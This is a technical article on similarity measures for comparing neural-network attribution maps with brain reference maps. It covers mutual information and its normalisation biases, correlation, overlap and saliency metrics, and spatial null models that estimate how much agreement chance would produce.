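Empty background can make unrelated maps look alike, and it can also reverse a ranking. For example, the 100 voxels could sit in the middle of an image with 300 more that are 0 in every map. A map that gives 1 to every voxel in the brain and 0 to the background is constant inside the brain, so it provides no information about faces there and has a mutual information of 0. Over the whole image, its mutual information rises to 0.157 nats, because every voxel outside the brain has a reference value of 0. Map A falls from 0.340 to 0.143 nats, because most reference values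 are now 0 and easy to guess without a map. The brain outline therefore ranks above Map A, even though Map A finds 80% of the more active voxels.

The correlation with the signed reference remains 0 for the outline and is 0.65 for map A. With the absolute value of the reference, correlation barely separates the two, at 0.58 for the outline and 0.61 for map A. Researchers therefore need to leave the background out of correlations as well.

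Even when computed over the right voxels, a mutual information score has no natural scale. Map A's 0.340 nats is 36% of the reference's entropy, 77% of map A's own entropy, and 49% of the average of the two. All three percentages come from the same table of counts, but a reader who saw only one could judge the map very differently depending on which one it was.

A score is easier to interpret when we know how well two versions of the reference agree. In *Defining Image Memorability using the Visual Memory Schema*, Akagunduz, Bors and Evans (2019) measured this agreement for maps of the regions that made people remember a photograph. They split their 90 participants into random halves and compared the halves' maps. They used both correlation and mutual information because correlation has a fixed scale, while mutual information depends on the entropy of the maps. For photographs that people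 had really seen before, the halves' maps correlated at 0.67 on average. Maps of where people look correlated with the memory maps at only 0.47, and mutual information was also lower for this comparison. Akagunduz and colleagues could therefore conclude that eye movements do not fully explain the memory maps, without deciding whether 0.47 is high in general. Neuroscientists could split the participants behind a GLM map in the same way.

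Their two measures agreed, but none of their maps had negative values, so sign-blindness could not have caused a disagreement.

### What goes wrong when researchers normalise it

Researchers usually supply the missing scale by dividing mutual information by an entropy, so that a perfect match scores 1. Network scientists have studied this normalised mutual information most closely, because they use it to test community detection, in which an algorithm divides a network, such as a set of people and their friendships, into tightly connected groups. They compare these groups with the true ones. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman argue that the usual score, which divides by the average entropy of the two groupings, has two biases.

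One bias is in mutual information itself. If you send the reference to someone who already has the attribution map, mutual information is how much the map shortens the message per voxel. But the receiver also needs a table of how often each score occurs with each reference value to use the map, and the standard formula leaves out the length of that table. Newman, Cantwell and Young pointed out in *Improved mutual information measure for clustering, classification, and community detection* that this length can be large, and proposed a "reduced" mutual information that subtracts it.

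In the 100-voxel example, 153 different tables are possible for map A once the row and column totals are known. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes ln 153 = 5.0 nats, or 0.05 per voxel, which reduces map A's score from 0.34 to 0.29. The random map with 50 values has a much larger table, which takes about 0.73 nats per voxel to identify. This reduces its score from 0.56 to about −0.17, so map A now scores higher. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman use a more efficient encoding for uneven tables, which are common when a grouping resembles the true one.

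The other bias comes from dividing by an average that includes the entropy of the map under test. Suppose a map splits each of the reference's three groups at random into four equal parts, giving it twelve values. It still determines the reference completely, so its mutual information is 0.950 nats, compared with 0.673 for map C. But its entropy is 2.337 nats, so dividing by the average entropy reverses the order, with 0.58 for the twelve-value map and 0.83 for map C. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman recommend dividing by a quantity that depends only on the reference. The simplest choice is the reference's entropy, which gives 1 for the twelve-value map and 0.71 for map C. This divisor is the same for every map, so it cannot affect the ranking.

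They tested the consequences on artificial networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes with known groups. Every version of mutual information they tried favoured an algorithm called InfoMap when the network was large and its groups were distinct. For smaller networks or less distinct groups, the best algorithm was a form of modularity maximisation, which looks for groups with more internal connections than chance would produce. Users can adjust this method to find larger or smaller groups. The usual normalised score mostly favoured a setting that produces many small groups, whereas the corrected score favoured the standard setting.

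The number of groups each setting found supports the corrected score. In networks of 3,200 nodes, the setting for small groups found far too many. The standard setting found too few, but its error was smaller. The usual score also indicated that the setting for small groups had found structure in networks where the connections were so mixed that every algorithm should have failed. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* gives a mathematical argument that the usual score has this weakness, which is greatest when an algorithm finds more groups than exist.

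Correcting only the normalisation made the results worse. Dividing by the average entropy penalises groupings with many groups, and this penalty had partly offset the bias from leaving out the information needed to describe the table. Researchers who correct one bias should therefore correct the other.

Only some of this applies to attribution maps. A researcher who sorts continuous scores into bins gets the same kind of table as a network scientist, so both biases can occur. Giving every map the same number of equally full bins gives them all the same entropy, which removes the normalisation problem but not the bias from ignoring the information needed to describe the table.

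Thomas and colleagues neither binned nor normalised their maps, so neither bias affects their scores directly. The recommended normalisation would have been meaningless for their maps anyway, because it divides by entropy, and the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units and can be negative. For example, it is 0 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but −0.69 if the same values are halved. The information needed to describe the table has no exact counterpart either, because the nearest-neighbour method doesn't use a table.

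The normalisation √(1 − e^(−2I)) works for continuous data. It converts mutual information I into the correlation that Gaussian variables with the same mutual information would have. *Estimating Mutual Information and Pearson Correlation on Neural Evoked Responses* (Hukari, Cotroneo and Salmelin, 2026) uses it to compare the time courses of brain signals. It preserves the ranking but magnifies small values. An estimate of 0.02 nats, which could easily be an estimation error, becomes 0.20. Hukari and colleagues advise researchers to interpret the order of the scores rather than their absolute size.

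None of these corrections deals with direction. Map B would still get a perfect score after both of Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman's changes, because in their field changing a grouping's labels does not change the grouping.

### When mutual information is the better choice

Mutual information is a natural choice when the reference consists of categories, such as a brain atlas that assigns each voxel to a numbered region. Correlating attribution scores with the region numbers would be pointless, because renumbering the regions would change the result. Mutual information measures how strongly the scores depend on the region, however the regions are numbered. But an atlas with many small regions will produce some mutual information by chance, as the random map with 50 values did.

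Mutual information also helps when a researcher doesn't know what shape the relation should have. Taking absolute values works only if the scores rise on both sides of zero. Suppose the reference is a measure of blood flow with values of 1, 2 and 3, all equally common, and the attribution scores are 1, 0 and 1. As in the earlier example with reference values −1, 0 and 1, the correlation is 0 and the mutual information is 0.637 nats, but taking absolute values no longer helps because no value is negative. Using each value's distance from 2 would give a correlation of 1, but the researcher would first have to know that 2 was the turning point. Mutual information can reveal such a relation without that knowledge, and a scatter plot can then show its shape.

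Hukari and colleagues' results suggest that mutual information is also useful for signals that are related but not identical. They simulated brain responses and compared Pearson correlation with three estimators of mutual information. When they shifted one of two matching signals slightly in time, the correlation could fall below the level expected from noise, whereas the nearest-neighbour and binned estimates usually stayed above it. Those two estimates were also less affected by a few extreme values in one signal. Pearson correlation was slightly better at detecting a match in noisy signals, and Hukari and colleagues prefer it for finding signals of exactly the same shape. Their simulations used time series, so the result for shifted signals may not apply to a brain map that is a few voxels out of place.

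The extra sensitivity of mutual information can be a drawback. Hukari and colleagues also compared one sensor with all the others in a recording of the brain's magnetic fields. Every sensor shared more information with the chosen one than noise would explain, according to every estimator of mutual information, but several had no detectable correlation with it. All the sensors had recorded responses to the same pictures, but also the same interference, such as eye blinks, so a high score could come from either.

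Mutual information's blindness to sign is an advantage in randomisation checks, where a researcher wants to know whether any trace of the original map survives when the network's weights are random. Randomising the weights scrambles the gradients, but Input×Gradient still multiplies them by the same brain activity, so its scores can remain large in the same places while their signs change. Suppose two maps have scores of 3 or −3 in the same 20 of 100 voxels, with unrelated signs, and 0 elsewhere. Their correlation is 0, which would suggest that the map had changed completely, but their mutual information is 0.500 nats because their non-zero scores are in the same voxels.

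This might explain part of the conflict between the fMRI benchmark, which used mutual information for these checks, and the EEG study by Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, which relied partly on correlation. The DeepLift, LRP and Input×Gradient maps looked more changed in the EEG study than in the benchmark, which is the effect scrambled signs would have. Scrambled signs would not explain why Guided Backpropagation changed a lot in the benchmark and little in the EEG study, so the data or the networks must also have contributed. Computing both measures on both sets of maps would show how much of the conflict comes from the signs.

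## What do correlation and overlap scores measure instead?

Pearson correlation gives a reversed map a score of −1, while mutual information gives it the maximum score. But correlation has weaknesses too, and researchers also compare maps with rank correlations, overlap scores and measures from eye-movement research. Each measure penalizes different errors, so the choice of measure can change which attribution method ranks first. Smoothing or thresholding the maps differently before comparing them can also change the ranking.

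### Correlating values or ranks

If each voxel is a point in a scatter plot, Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the two maps,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the correlation r unchanged, so the maps can be in different units. But a few extreme values can dominate the result. Suppose two unrelated maps of 1,000 voxels each have a standard deviation of 1. If one voxel at the edge of the brain scores 30 in both maps, r rises from 0 to about 0.47. Smoothing also affects r, because a speckled attribution map will correlate poorly with a smooth reference even if its speckles are in the right area.

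Researchers also use Pearson correlation to compare attribution methods with one another. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) did this for 1,000 photographs in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*. The average correlation between maps from different methods was 0.48 for one network and 0.22 for another.

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank within its map, then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the extreme voxel in the example would have almost no effect. However, ranking also magnifies faint noise. Suppose two maps give similar high scores to the same tenth of the brain and tiny, unrelated scores to the rest. Their Pearson correlation is close to 1, but their Spearman correlation is only 0.27, because nine-tenths of the ranks come from noise. If the researcher first sets the tiny scores to exactly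 zero, those voxels all share one rank and the Spearman correlation rises to nearly 1. Researchers therefore have to decide how to handle small values before using Spearman correlation on brain maps.

### Overlap with a marked region

Many references only mark a region, such as a tumour or the areas that a disease affects. The usual score is then Dice overlap. The researcher picks a threshold, marks the voxels whose attribution scores exceed it, and computes

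Dice = 2 × (voxels marked in both maps) / (voxels marked in one map + voxels marked in the other)

Dice is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they share no voxels. Both false positives and misses lower it. Voxels that neither map marks, such as empty background, don't affect it. The score also doesn't depend on how far a voxel is above the threshold or, if the researcher took absolute values, on whether its original value was positive or negative. Intersection over union, which is common in computer vision, is the number of shared voxels divided by the number that either map marks. It equals Dice/(2 − Dice), so the two scores always rank maps in the same order.

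Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that intersection over union favours maps that cover the whole of an object, although a network may need only part of it. They propose relevance mass accuracy, the share of all attribution that falls inside the target region:

mass accuracy = (sum of scores inside the region) / (sum of all scores)

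This measure doesn't penalise a map for missing most of the region. A map with one high score inside the region and zeros everywhere else gets a perfect result. Any score outside the region lowers the result, including low scores spread over a large area. The scores must not be negative, because positive and negative scores could cancel in the sums. Arras and colleagues worked with colour images, which have three scores per pixel, and tried ten ways of combining them into one non-negative number. For each attribution method and measure, they reported the result from whichever way scored best.

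Their second measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region. This equals the Dice score when the threshold makes both maps mark K pixels, so the researcher has no threshold to adjust.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses every threshold instead of choosing one. For each threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of the region's voxels that the map marks against the share of outside voxels that it marks. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random voxel inside the region has a higher score than a random voxel outside it, counting ties as half, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

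Suppose a brain has 1,000 voxels and the reference marks a region of 100. A sparse map gives 30 voxels in the region a score of 1 and all other voxels 0. A broad map gives the whole region and 100 voxels outside it a score of 1, and all other voxels 0. A hazy map gives every voxel in the region a score of 10 and all other voxels 2.

| Map | Mass accuracy | Dice at the best threshold | AUC | Pearson correlation |
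|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Broad | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Hazy | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mass accuracy ranks the maps in the opposite order to the other three measures. The sparse map would be the best of the three if the network used only those 30 voxels. The hazy map has the lowest mass accuracy only because of its constant background, and subtracting 2 from every score in the map would raise its mass accuracy to 1.

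The AUC of the broad map is very high, even though half of the voxels it marks are wrong, because the 100 false positives are only 11% of the 900 voxels outside the region. Including another 9,000 empty voxels from around the head would raise the AUC to 0.995, while Dice would stay at 0.67. A brain mask is therefore necessary when computing AUC, but even with one, false positives lower the AUC only slightly when the region is small.

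### Comparing local patterns

None of these measures uses the positions of the voxels, except to pair up the two maps. Structural similarity (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge distorted photographs, compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. In each window, μ stands for a map's mean, σ² for its variance and σₓᵧ for the covariance between the maps:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

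The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare average levels, and the second factors compare the pattern and its contrast.

SSIM detects blurring and lost detail, but it is not well suited to attribution maps. It depends on the maps' scale, so if one map is exactly twice the other, their SSIM is only about 0.64. Two blank windows score 1, so if 80% of the windows are blank in both maps, the average is about 0.8 even if the rest have nothing in common. A window whose mean is well away from zero also scores close to 1 when the other map reverses its signs, because both factors in SSIM's numerator become negative and their product is positive. Researchers who use SSIM should therefore rescale the maps, leave out the background and avoid signed scores.

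### What eye-movement research found

Researchers who predict where people look in photographs have studied these differences most thoroughly. They call their predictions saliency maps. Many papers use the same name for attribution maps, but the predictions describe people's gaze rather than a network's decisions. Their reference is a set of recorded fixations, the points where people's eyes rest, which researchers often blur into a continuous map.

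Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared eight scores on 300 photographs, each with fixations from 39 people. Besides Pearson correlation and AUC, they included:

- normalised scanpath saliency, which standardises the predicted map and averages its values at the fixated points
- histogram intersection, which scales both maps to a total of 1 and adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel
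- Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost by using the predicted map in place of the real one
- information gain, which measures how much better a map predicts fixations than a baseline does
- shuffled AUC, which compares the fixated points with points that people looked at in other photographs
- earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving its values around.

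They scored two simple predictions of where people look in photographs. One was a blob in the centre of every photograph, since people tend to look there. The other used one person's fixations to predict everyone else's.

| Score | Central blob | One person's fixations | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.38 | 0.53 | One person |
| Normalised scanpath saliency | 0.92 | 1.65 | One person |
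| AUC | 0.78 | 0.80 | One person |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.51 | 0.64 | One person |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 3.72 | 3.48 | One person |
| Histogram intersection | 0.45 | 0.38 | Central blob |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) | 1.24 | 6.19 | Central blob |
| Information gain | 0 | −8.49 | Central blob |

One person's map is empty in many places where other people looked, and the last three scores penalise such misses most. Bylinskii and colleagues confirmed this by deleting a random quarter of the correct map's above-average pixels. The correlation fell from 1 to 0.85, which is 15% of the way to chance. Kullback–Leibler divergence became worse than chance, because it treats a prediction of zero as meaning that nobody could look there. Earth mover's distance moved only 2% of the way to chance, because values from neighbouring pixels had to move only a short distance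 to fill the gaps.

The same differences affected the ranking of published models. The rankings by correlation, normalised scanpath saliency, AUC, earth mover's distance and histogram intersection agreed fairly well, with Spearman correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 between them. Kullback–Leibler divergence and information gain agreed with each other but much less with the rest. Shuffled AUC also gave a different ranking, because it penalises models for predicting that people look at the centre. Bylinskii and colleagues note that the scores agree much better once researchers adjust the models for centre bias, blur and scale. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from these properties of the predictions, and less from what the models have learned about gaze.

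In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) showed that no single map can do best on every score, even if it comes from the true distribution of fixations. The best map for correlation with a blurred reference is the true distribution with the same blur, while the best map for normalised scanpath saliency is the distribution without blur. They proposed that each model should predict a probability distribution, which can then be used to calculate the best map for each score. When they did this for six models, the models ranked in the same order on every score.

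Researchers can't apply this solution directly to attribution maps, because attribution scores aren't probabilities and so don't give a distribution from which to calculate the best map for each measure. But researchers can still match the blur of the two maps before correlating them.

Other researchers have used the eye-movement scores to evaluate attribution maps. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) used ten measures to compare eight attribution methods on microscope images of lymph nodes. Their reference map came from a second network, designed to be interpretable by showing which parts of an image resemble typical examples. SmoothGrad and a method that hides parts of the image generally came closest to the reference, though the ranking of methods varied between networks.

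Amorim and colleagues averaged each method's rank over the ten measures, which hides any disagreement between the measures. The average also gives some kinds of mistake extra weight, because three of the ten measures are versions of AUC and two others are averages of the pixel-by-pixel error. They also suggest that their smooth reference maps may have favoured attribution methods that produce smooth maps.

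### An overlap score for Alzheimer's disease

Smoothing also had a large effect in a study of Alzheimer's disease. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish structural brain scans of 250 patients from those of 252 healthy people. The best type of network was right about 87% of the time, compared with 81% for a linear support vector machine (SVM). The researchers explained the network's output for every test scan using LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, and averaged the results into one map per method.

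Wang and colleagues made a yes-or-no reference map from a meta-analysis of 77 studies, which together reported 773 places where the disease affects the brain. Because this map doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects, they used the absolute values of the attribution scores. They didn't know how much the pooled studies' results had been smoothed, so they tried each attribution map unsmoothed and with 16 smoothing widths from 1 to 32 mm. Combined with 50 thresholds, this gave 850 versions of each attribution map to compare with the reference.

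| Map | Best Dice | Blur at the best Dice | Gain from smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm | up to 0.19 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm | up to 0.16 |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm | up to 0.18 |
| SVM weights | 0.479 | 12 mm | more than 0.3 |

Integrated Gradients had the highest Dice score, but only by 0.01, and each score comes from a single averaged map. The ranking may also depend on the smoothing. If the gains in the last column are relative to the unsmoothed maps, Guided Grad-CAM would have ranked first without smoothing, at about 0.38 against 0.36.

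Searching 850 versions gives every method its best chance, which is fair for comparing methods. But the search uses the reference to choose the settings, so the Dice values are best cases. A researcher studying a disease without a good meta-analysis could not choose the settings this way.

The wide blur probably compensates mainly for the imprecision of the meta-analysis. Wang and colleagues also made artificial scans by brightening the hippocampus, so they knew exactly where the difference was. On these scans, the three attribution methods needed a blur of 1 mm or none. Integrated Gradients again scored highest, with Dice values of 0.703 for scans based on one person and 0.804 for scans based on many.

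Wang and colleagues also computed ROC and precision-recall curves. Precision is the share of marked voxels that lie in the reference region, and recall is the share of the region that the map marks. The precision-recall curves were best at about the same amount of smoothing as Dice. This is expected, because Dice at any threshold is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The ROC curves were no use for choosing the smoothing, because the area under them kept growing as the blur increased, until the maps that scored best selected no voxels in the brain. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the affected regions, which is also why AUC penalised the broad map so little.

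A later abstract, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), reports the same best Dice values for the three attribution methods but only 0.363 for the SVM, now using its "activation patterns". If these are the patterns that Haufe and colleagues recommend in place of weights, they should match a voxel-by-voxel meta-analysis better than the weights did. The score may be low because Alzheimer's disease shrinks many parts of the brain together. A pattern would then mark a large area, and Dice would penalise any part of it outside the regions that the meta-analysis marks.

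### A correlation that keeps the sign

Wang and colleagues asked only where the important voxels were. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, also wanted to know whether activity in a voxel counted for or against a mental state. They object to using ordinary maps of brain activity as references for three reasons:

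- Such a map doesn't show where additional activity would make the correct state less likely.
- It describes a whole population, whereas a network's gradient depends on the individual scan.
- Using it as the standard assumes that it contains all the relevant information.

They also distinguish activity from information. An area that is active in every task doesn't help tell the tasks apart, so a good attribution map should leave it out.

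The first objection applies only weakly to the fMRI benchmark by Thomas and colleagues, because its GLM maps contrast one state with the others and include negative values. The other two objections apply more strongly, because Thomas and colleagues compared even individual attribution maps with group references.

McClure and colleagues made a separate reference for each person and task by subtracting the person's average map over all tasks from their map for that task. They then computed the Pearson correlation between this reference and the attribution map, keeping the signs of both. In a second test, they asked how a scan from one task would have to change to look like one from another task, and used the difference between the person's maps for the two tasks as the reference. Their third objection still partly applies to both references, because a difference between two activity maps doesn't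 show information that exists only in combinations of voxels.

They first tried this on artificial images of 32 × 32 pixels with three classes, A, B and C. Each class activates one small square of its own, shares one square with each of the other two classes, and activates three squares that are common to all. An active pixel has a value of 1 before noise. For class A, subtracting the average over the classes gives these reference values:

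| Square active in | Value in the class A image | Average over classes | Reference value for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A and B, or A and C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only, or C only | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B and C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

This reference is hard for Input×Gradient to match because Input×Gradient scores are 0 wherever the image is 0, even where activity would count against class A. Even if the gradient matched the reference perfectly, multiplying it by the noise-free image would reduce the correlation from 1 to 0.72. McClure and colleagues observed this problem in their maps, which lost negative evidence in inactive areas.

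They then used real scans of 965 people from the Human Connectome Project, keeping 95 of those people for testing. The networks had to identify which of seven tasks a person was doing. One network had adversarial training, in which it learned from scans with small changes chosen to mislead it. Such training makes a network's output less sensitive to tiny input changes and its gradients less noisy. That network's gradient maps correlated best with both kinds of reference.

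In a preprint with the same title, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) compared six kinds of map and found that Input×Gradient had the lowest correlation with both references, lower even than the gradient of a linear model. The models' accuracies ranged only from 97.4% to 98.9%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Models with similar accuracy can therefore produce maps that differ greatly in how well they correlate with the references.

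The published article added a simple classifier that compares each scan with the average map for every task. It had done best on the artificial images when the active squares were always in the same place. On real brain scans, where the active areas vary from person to person, its accuracy was 91.3% and its maps matched the first kind of reference worst of all. Its maps would probably have scored higher against a reference based on group averages.

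The reference shows which changes in activity would make a scan look more like a given task, so it favours gradients, just as setting voxels to zero favoured Input×Gradient in the fMRI benchmark. Input×Gradient's low score therefore doesn't establish that it describes the network inaccurately.

Still, McClure and colleagues' signed correlations with individual references support the benchmark's finding that gradients match brain activity better than Input×Gradient does. Both studies used Connectome data, so the agreement may not hold for other scans.

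### Matching the measure to the question

The high score for Integrated Gradients in the Alzheimer's study is compatible with the low scores for the closely related Input×Gradient here, because the similarity measures differ. A signed correlation can penalise a map for losing the sign of the evidence, which Dice ignores when it is computed on absolute values. The appropriate measure depends on what the researcher wants to know.

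| Question | Suitable measure | What to decide before computing it |
|---|---|---|
| Do high scores fall on raised activity and low scores on reduced activity? | Pearson correlation | Keep both signs, use a brain mask and match the blur of the maps |
| Do high scores fall in the right places, whatever the direction of the effect? | Pearson correlation with the absolute reference, or Dice if the reference only marks regions | Whether negative attribution scores count as important, and a threshold for Dice |
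| Does the attribution stay inside a region, even if it covers only part of it? | Relevance mass accuracy | How to make the scores non-negative, and whether to subtract a constant background |
| Is the order of the scores right, whatever their spacing? | Spearman correlation, or AUC if the reference only marks regions | Use a brain mask, and decide whether to set faint scores to zero |
| Could the scores rise and then fall as the reference value increases? | Mutual information, with a scatter plot to show the direction | Use a brain mask and choose the number of neighbours or bins |
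| How far from the right place are the mistakes? | Earth mover's distance | Make the scores non-negative and give both maps the same total |

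## How much agreement would chance produce?

A similarity score is evidence that an attribution map and a reference are related only if unrelated maps would rarely score as high. Unrelated brain maps can score high because they are smooth, meaning that neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values. This spatial autocorrelation is partly biological, since many properties of the brain change gradually from place to place, and partly a result of the blurring that researchers apply to their images. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts its typical range at tens of millimetres, which is many voxels. A smooth map has a few broad peaks and valleys, so if a peak in one map happens to fall in the same place as a peak in the other, thousands of voxels agree.

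### Why 200,000 voxels are not 200,000 observations

If all N voxels were independent, the correlation between two unrelated maps would have a standard error of 1/√N. With 200,000 voxels that is about 0.002, and 95% of unrelated pairs would have correlations between −0.004 and 0.004. Now suppose both maps are divided into the same 500 patches of 400 voxels, and within each map all the voxels in a patch have the same value. There are still 200,000 voxels but only 500 independent pairs of values, so the standard error is 0.045 and the range widens to ±0.09. A correlation of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of a relation in the first case but could easily arise by chance in the second.

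Real maps change gradually, so there are no patches to count. The effective number of observations depends on how strongly each pair of voxels is correlated within each map:

1/N_eff = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ ρₓ(i, j) ρᵧ(i, j)

Here ρₓ(i, j) is the correlation between voxels i and j that the smoothness of the first map produces, and ρᵧ(i, j) is the same for the second map. In the patch example, each voxel has a correlation of 1 with the 400 voxels in its patch, including itself, and 0 with all others. The sum is 200,000 × 400 = 80 million, and dividing by N² gives 1/500.

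The formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, so chance agreement increases only when both maps are smooth. If either map is pure speckle, only the i = j terms remain and N_eff is 200,000, however smooth the other map is. Against a smooth reference, a smooth attribution map is therefore more likely than a speckled one to get a high score by chance. When attribution methods produce maps of different smoothness, each method needs its own estimate of chance agreement, even if the reference is the same.

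*Null map performance*, a 2026 benchmark from the brain-map comparison toolbox NiSpace, puts the effective number at only roughly 10 for maps with realistic smoothness, whether researchers divide the brain into 70 regions or 400. The standard error would then be about 0.3.

### Why shuffling the voxels does not work

Shuffling the voxels of one map underestimates how much agreement chance would produce. The test shuffles the map many times and counts how often the shuffled map scores as high as the real one, but shuffling turns a smooth map into speckle, which has a much narrower range of chance correlations. In the patch example, the test would use a standard error of 0.002 instead of 0.045, and 92% of unrelated pairs would come out as significantly related at the 5% level. In NiSpace's simulations, shuffling gave false-positive rates of 60–70%, about what one would expect with 200 regions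 and an effective number of 10.

Changing the similarity measure doesn't solve the problem. Two unrelated maps with 10 bins each score about 0.0002 nats by the approximation given earlier for binned mutual information, if all 200,000 voxels are independent. If there are only 500 independent patches, they score 0.081 nats, or 400 times as much. In that case, shuffling would still give a chance level of about 0.0002 nats, when the correct level is 0.081.

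Nearest-neighbour estimates can have even larger errors. Suppose the voxels in each patch also differ by a tiny amount of independent noise. A voxel's nearest neighbours in the scatter plot then come from its own patch. Its value in one map identifies the patch, and the patch nearly determines its value in the other map, so the estimate for two unrelated maps is about ln 500 = 6.2 nats. Real maps don't have such sharp patches, so the effect should be much weaker. Still, researchers should compare the mutual information of smooth maps with that of null maps rather than with zero.

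### How to make a null map

A null map has to be as smooth as the original but have no true relation to the reference. The spin test, which Alexander-Bloch and colleagues proposed in 2018, does this by rotating the map:

1. Inflate the folded surface of the cortex into a sphere, carrying the map's values along.
2. Rotate the sphere by a random angle.
3. Give each location the value that has landed on it, and return the map to the folded surface.
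4. Compute the similarity between the rotated map and the reference.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times and find the share of rotated maps that score at least as high as the original.

Rotation moves the pattern without changing it. However, each hemisphere has an area without cortex on its inner side, and rotation moves this gap into the map. The method also requires a surface, so it doesn't work for voxels deep in the brain.

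Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, build new maps instead. Their software, BrainSMASH, works from a variogram, a curve that shows how much pairs of locations differ on average at each distance:

1. Compute the variogram of the original map.
2. Shuffle the map's values, which destroys both the pattern and the smoothness.
3. Blur the shuffled map to make it smooth again.
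4. Rescale it and add some random noise so that its variogram matches the original as closely as possible.
5. Try several amounts of blur and keep the one that matches best.

Researchers can then replace the new values with the original ones in the same rank order, so that the null map also has the original distribution of values. *Recommendations for spatial nulls*, an online guide accompanying a comparison of null methods, calls this method the only realistic option for high-resolution volumes, so it is the natural choice for voxel maps like those in the fMRI benchmark. Either procedure works with any similarity measure, because the researcher computes the same score for every null map.

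### Do null maps control false positives?

Markello and Misic (2021) compared ten methods for estimating chance agreement, using simulated pairs of maps whose smoothness and true correlation they controlled. Methods that ignored spatial structure produced too many false positives, and methods that preserved it did better but still had inflated rates. According to Koussis and colleagues' summary of the results, both the spin test and BrainSMASH-type methods produced 2 to 10 times the expected number of false positives on very smooth maps, or 10% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

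Koussis and colleagues developed a third approach, eigenstrapping. It breaks a map into coarse-to-fine wave patterns that depend on the shape of the brain, and randomly mixes patterns of similar wavelength. They tested it on 1,000 pairs of unrelated maps at each of seven levels of smoothness, where 0 is pure noise and 3 is very smooth. A correct method would find a relation in 5% of the pairs.

| Method | False positives at smoothness 2 | False positives at smoothness 3 |
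|---|---|---|
| Eigenstrapping | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| BrainSMASH | 29.2% | 36.3% |

The developers ran this test themselves and chose the number of wave patterns based on the smoothness of the simulated maps. The methods also disagreed on real data. When Koussis and colleagues compared a map of gene expression with a map of cognitive functions, the same correlation had a p-value of 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping.

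NiSpace's benchmark favours yet another method, Moran spectral randomization, which kept false positives close to 5% at realistic levels of smoothness. On very smooth maps, all the methods it tested produced too many false positives. *Recommendations for spatial nulls* suggests running several methods and interpreting only the results that most of them support, though it gives no rule for how many should agree. This approach seems sensible for attribution maps, especially after heavy smoothing.

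Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* that null maps can also be too strict, with the spin test and BrainSMASH often missing real correlations when some parts of a map are smoother than others. They recommend resampling the participants instead. The researcher draws a new group from the original one, with some people appearing more than once, and recomputes the group maps and their correlation. After 500 rounds, the spread of the correlations gives a confidence interval.

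In simulations, resampling participants detected more correlations than the null maps did. But each test map was a real map of cortical thickness, rotated until it had a chosen correlation with a map of the brain's folds. By the spin test's logic, a rotated map agrees with another map only by chance, so failing to flag it isn't a mistake. Researchers comparing an attribution map with a reference need both methods, because resampling shows how much a score would change with other participants, and null maps show whether an unrelated smooth map could have matched it.

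### Null maps from other networks

Smoothness isn't the only thing that unrelated maps can share. An attribution map often follows the anatomy of the scan, particularly if the method multiplies by the input, and the reference follows anatomy too. Rotating the map breaks this link, so even a network that had learned nothing about the condition could beat rotated maps. Researchers can get a stricter comparison by computing attribution maps in the usual way from a network or an input that has no connection with the condition. (A filter that marks the edges in each image is a cruder alternative that needs no network.)

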